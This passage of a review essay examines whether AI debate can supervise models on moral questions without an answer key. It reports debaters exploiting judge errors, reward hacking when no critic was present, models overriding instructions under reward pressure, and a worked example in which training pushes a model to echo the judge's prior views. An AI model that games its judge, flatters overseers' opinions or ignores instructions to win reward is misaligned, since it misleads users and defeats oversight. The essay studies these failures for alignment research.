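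Recruiting judges from both sides, as in the earlier proposal for moral debates, would also separate the two types. This would work only for groups of judges, because one person can't start out on both sides.

The test requires researchers to know which case is stronger, which seems to need an answer key. They can do without one by weakening one side's argument in a way that people on both sides would recognise, such as replacing a source with a bare assertion or leaving an objection unanswered. The weakened version has to be as long and fluent as the original. Otherwise the test couldn't distinguish Nadia from a judge who always picks the longer speech.

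Carro and colleagues' moral debates can't show whether the judge's verdicts depended on the quality of the arguments. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ruled on each dilemma many times, but the researchers didn't deliberately weaken either side's arguments to see whether the verdicts changed. A judge that weighed the arguments and one that ignored them could both give consistent verdicts.

Radharapu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o favored one side regardless of the argument by giving it bare answers such as "yes" and "no". It scored them all very low and was extremely neutral between the sides, so it doesn't seem to reward a position just for being stated. But the researchers removed the arguments from both sides at once, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger argument could overcome a leaning.

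### Whether any measure is neutral

A more basic objection to all these measures is that each assumes something about what good judgment is, and people disagree about that. Rewarding agreement between opponents assumes that consensus is valuable, and even rewarding responsiveness assumes that judges should be open to argument. Someone who believes that bribery is simply wrong might prefer a judge like Tom, who can't be talked into accepting it, and see Nadia's openness as a weakness. Choosing a measure can therefore mean taking a side on the question being debated.

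Hewitt and colleagues respond that people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a fair procedure for discussing it. That helps, but it moves some of the disagreement to the procedure. They acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that deliberative polling comes from a Western liberal tradition that communitarian or Confucian thinkers may not share.

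A more modest defence is that measures can be useful by ruling out procedures that almost everybody would consider bad, even if they don't identify good judgment. Irving and Askell cite a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Otherwise identical résumés got different numbers of replies depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have mattered. Researchers could test a debate the same way, by changing a name in a moral dilemma or the order of the arguments and checking whether the verdict changes.

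Several weak tests can be strong together. Suppose a bad procedure passes each of four tests half the time, while a good one passes each 90% of the time. If the results are independent, the good procedure passes all four 66% of the time ($0.9^4$) and the bad one only 6% of the time ($0.5^4$).

The results often won't be independent, though. Tom would pass tests of stability, persistence and later endorsement simply because he never changes his mind. Researchers would learn almost nothing new from more tests of that kind. A test of responsiveness is more useful because a stubborn judge would fail it. A gullible judge might pass that test but fail to give a stable verdict when different debaters make equally good cases.

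Irving and Askell also expected comparisons between procedures to be more reliable than claims that any one procedure works. For example, researchers might show that judges respond more to argument in debate than in consultancy without showing that either is good enough. Irving and Askell thought negative results would be easier to believe as well, since a procedure that fails with today's systems is unlikely to work with more capable ones.

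Comparisons are harder when the measures conflict. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, chatbots moved average opinion in the same direction as deliberation but didn't bring the two parties closer together. Whether that counts as success depends on how much consensus matters, which can't be determined from the data. Developers could also make a measure less reliable by training a model to score well on it, since the model might learn to exploit the measure's weaknesses. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a training target.

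For questions that people can't judge reliably, Irving and Askell suggest that AI systems should admit the uncertainty and leave the decision to further human deliberation. They think waiting is usually safe, even if it isn't the best option. But waiting favors people who prefer the status quo. For example, a town that puts off deciding on a fuel tax has no tax in the meantime, which is what the tax's opponents wanted.

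## Whether debate can supervise AI without an answer key

A developer who trains a model on moral and policy questions has to reward some answers over others, even when nobody knows which are right. The case for letting debate decide the reward goes like this:

1. Debate improves people's judgment on disputed facts.
2. It does so by exposing flaws that the judge would otherwise miss.
3. Arguments about values have flaws of the same kind.
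4. So a judge's verdict after a debate is a better training signal than the same judge's verdict without one.

### Debate and disputed facts

In the experiments described earlier, people became more accurate after debates about COVID-19 and about technology. But nobody had trained those debaters to win over those judges. A training run would do that over a huge number of debates, and the gain in accuracy might disappear. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every game worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

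The best reply is that debate has still helped judges when researchers trained the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters practised on reading-comprehension questions, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The 2026 training experiments described below also suggest that debate works with trained debaters, so the claim about disputed facts is fairly well supported.

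### Seeing a flaw or taking the critic's word

A judge can become more accurate just by copying a debater who knows more, without noticing any flaw in the arguments. That may be sensible on a question about chemistry, but on a moral question it would let the model make the decision that debate was meant to leave to the judge.

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues gives some evidence on which of the two happens. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

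The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each class of answer, correct or incorrect,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of answers the judge rightly put in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly put there and $FN$ the number it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its scores are 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

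Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models. Those were also the only pairings in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The proposer could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so superior problem-solving doesn't explain why debate failed in the other two.

Where debate helped, the judges usually worked through the solution themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In one of the failed pairings, between two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did this for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, the share fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking who was right.

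This supports the idea that debate works by exposing flaws. A critic can name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can trace what happens. The gains also came mostly from the critic's first statement, and judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. But the experiment had only five pairings, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking disappeared together, so it can't show which mattered more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics and instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

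### Flaws in arguments about values

Many arguments about values contain flaws a judge can check. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that values are entangled with many facts. In a debate about a fuel tax, a critic can expose an invented statistic or a contradiction, or name a group of people the argument ignores.

Even after fixing every one of these flaws, people can disagree about how much each consideration matters. A program is wrong if it fails on one valid input, but the case for going to the concert instead of driving your brother home isn't wrong merely because he will be upset. Its defender can accept that and still think the concert matters more.

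*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the mathematical theory of debate, describes a protocol in which one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose they have agreed that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so Alice is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the papers she counted:

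$$\frac{2/3 - 1/2}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of those papers at random, and about a 94% chance with ten independent checks.

This works because everyone has already accepted the rule for combining the smaller claims, but on a moral question, that rule is often what people disagree about.

The protocol also works poorly when the evidence is nearly balanced. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a mistake about any one of them would overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. They think people should distrust such arguments when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment. That is reasonable for moral arguments too, but many dilemmas are hard because the considerations nearly balance. The honest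 result of many moral debates would therefore be a tie, and a protocol like this would work best on easier dilemmas, where it is least needed.

Theorists also need something to count as the right answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the problem as teaching a model to compute a function that people can't compute themselves, which assumes that the function has a right value. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate define correctness by people's judgments on the questions put to them. This definition can suit questions about values because it needs no answer key separate from human judgment, but it also builds in any flaws in those judgments.

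*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random noise in people's judgments from systematic error. As with the panels of judges described earlier, repetition reduces the noise but not the systematic error. For example, asking again won't correct a judge who always discounts the interests of people in the countryside.

Another difficulty is that arguments overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on tasks that are hard to supervise, partly because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. An opponent of the fuel tax might mention villagers without buses, night workers who finish after the last bus, and disabled people who can't use one. A judge who treats these as three unrelated objections may give too much weight to their shared point, that some people can't avoid driving.

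Defenders of debate can reply that people don't need to agree on a rule before they start. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* argues that debate suits the search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. A critic could help by pointing out that the judge's verdict on the concert conflicts with a principle the judge applied elsewhere. The conflict is a real flaw that the judge can recognise, but pointing it out doesn't settle whether to give up the principle or the verdict.

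### What "answering better" means for a moral dilemma

If debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad ones, researchers need to define what being better at this means for a moral dilemma.

Without an answer key, saying that debate works could mean that it predicts public opinion more accurately, but a developer who wants to reward popular answers can run a survey instead.

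It could also mean coming closer to the answer the judge would give after careful reflection, the standard that Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A model that knows a lot about how people come to regret broken promises might well predict the judge's considered view better than the judge can at the time. But researchers can't observe that view, as the previous section explained.

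The most testable advantage a critic could have over the judge is being better at finding flaws in arguments. Researchers could write 100 arguments about taxes and promises and plant in half of them a flaw that people on both sides would recognise, such as a contradiction. The critic and the judge would separately sort the arguments into flawed and sound, and the researchers would compare their macro-F1 scores. If the critic did no better, the results of Elasky and colleagues would give little reason to expect debate to help.

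A critic that did better would still only have shown that it can judge arguments. Someone can give a terrible argument for keeping a promise, and keeping it may still be right, so finding the flaw in the argument doesn't answer the moral question. Checking a program is different because a single failing input proves that the program is incorrect.

### Experiments that train models by debate

Training pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards by mistake, so a more accurate verdict isn't automatically a better training signal. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

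Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate reduces reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems and received no training. In the debate condition, one copy of the stronger model (Alice) wrote a solution, another (Bob) criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If the judge voted "correct" six times, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Both copies learned from their rewards.

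The researchers compared this with training Alice alone on the judge's votes, and with training her directly on the answer key. They used the key to measure accuracy in every condition, but to set rewards only in the last one.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
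| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. This modest gain is based on only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. More importantly, without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall. A developer with no answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

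The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique also helped, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and a single critique. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add little, but they measured verdicts without training on them.

The rewards also overrode the instructions during training. Alice learned to solve the problems even when the researchers told her to give wrong answers, and Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when they told him to be an honest broker and confirm them.

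The same paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. They too compared debate with a lone solver and with training on the answer key. The solver's accuracy rose under debate. With a weak judge, its final accuracy was between the results for the lone solver and for training on the answer key, though that comparison used a single random seed. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers had limited the length of its reasoning, which makes the result harder to apply to a model using its full ability.

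*Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports a smaller test on 10 coding questions, using selection instead of training. Selecting the judge's top choice from up to 20 answers lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. The remaining gains were too small to be statistically significant.

In both teams' training experiments, debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors, and the DeepMind team had to limit the length of critiques to control this.

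All of these experiments used questions with an answer key. The DeepMind researchers call transfer to questions without one the most critical open issue, and expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk when there is no objective answer. In the post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. That could work for questions such as whether code is easy to maintain, but the more powerful judge's verdict on a moral dilemma would still be an opinion.

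### What training would reward if verdicts repeated prior attitudes

Suppose a developer uses the DeepMind set-up on moral dilemmas, with a judge who thinks you should keep your promise to your brother. In 70% of debates the judge votes for that side whatever anyone says, and in the other 30% the judge votes for whoever argued better. Let $x$ be the share of attempts in which Alice defends the judge's preferred answer, $\lambda$ the share of debates that the arguments decide, and $s$ the chance that Alice argues better than Bob. Her average reward is

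$$(1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda s.$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, training would go roughly as follows.

1. Alice starts by defending each answer half the time, and she and Bob argue equally well. Defending the promise earns her 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 on average, and defending the concert earns 0.15.
2. Training makes the better-rewarded answer more common. Alice soon defends the promise nearly every time, and her average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.85, although her arguments are no better.
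3. Improving her arguments would earn far less. If she went from out-arguing Bob half the time to doing so 80% of the time, she would gain 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 0.70 for changing sides. She would probably lose even that, since Bob is a copy of the same model and improves too.
4. Once Alice always takes the judge's side, the only way left to earn more is to make a more polished case for it.
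5. The developer discards Bob and releases a model that gives Alice's opening answers. Users hear the judge's original opinion, perhaps with more impressive reasons than the judge had.

Even if whoever defended the concert always argued better, Alice would still earn 0.3 for defending it and 0.7 for defending the promise. With one judge, defending the side with the stronger case can earn more only if arguments decide more than half of the debates.

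Using several judges with different opinions helps less than one might hope. If 60% of them favour the promise, defending it earns 0.57 and defending the concert earns 0.43. Alice does best by defending the promise every time, so training with judges who are split 60–40 produces a model that always gives the same answer. If Alice can tell who is judging, she does even better by agreeing with each judge, much as Carro and colleagues' debaters often sided with a judge whose views they had read. Telling her to be sincere might not help, because training so easily overrode the instruction to Bob.

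If half the judges start on each side, their prior attitudes cancel out and any difference in reward comes from the arguments. This is the best remedy available, but the developer has to balance the judges on each question separately, because a group that is evenly split on taxes may not be evenly split on promises. On a question such as whether a court judge may take a bribe, balancing the group would give a tiny minority half the votes.

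The 30% in this example is invented, and people may be more open to argument than that. None of the moral debate experiments described earlier measured how open people are to argument. The responsiveness test from the previous section could measure this, and a developer should run it before training, because the reward will rise whether the model learns to reason or learns what the judge already thinks.

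### Ratings, a single adviser, or no signal

Even an imperfect debate might be better than the other options, and developers have to do something.

The simplest alternative is to have people rate the model's answers directly. If arguments never affected the verdict ($\lambda = 0$), debate would give Alice the same reward as asking the judge for an opinion beforehand, but with much more effort. The DeepMind team's practical reason for using model judges is that an attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, far too long for people to check. That hardly applies to a paragraph of moral advice, which developers can also show to a representative sample of people to see how their opinions differ. The weakness of ratings is that people may reward an answer whose conclusion they like without noticing that it rests on a false claim, which a critic could point out.

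A single adviser looks like the worst choice. Elasky and colleagues found that hearing only the proposer's defence made judges more willing to approve its answers in general, and the accuracy of the DeepMind model trained without a critic peaked and then fell. People have also followed a chatbot's advice towards opposite verdicts on the same moral dilemma. Training a lone adviser would reward skill at changing people's minds in whichever direction was easiest, whereas ratings at least reward answers that people already accept.

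A developer could also give no reward on questions of value. The model would still answer them, based on the text it learned from and habits from other training. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models became more left-leaning after being trained to follow instructions, so withholding a reward on moral questions doesn't guarantee neutral answers. Training the model to decline or to present both sides still uses a reward, one that favors neutrality even on questions where one side is plainly right.

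A more promising compromise is to use debate only for what a judge can check. A critic would name the most serious flaw in an answer, and judges from both sides of the issue would decide whether the flaw was real. The model would lose reward for a false claim, a contradiction or an ignored objection, whichever side it took. A single critique brought most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, so longer debates might add little.

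It would not reward the model for choosing either the promise or the concert, a gap that is perhaps appropriate without an answer key. It would also encourage the model to say very little, since that is the easiest way to avoid flaws. The developer would therefore also have to require a substantial argument and check that the model wasn't learning to be vague.
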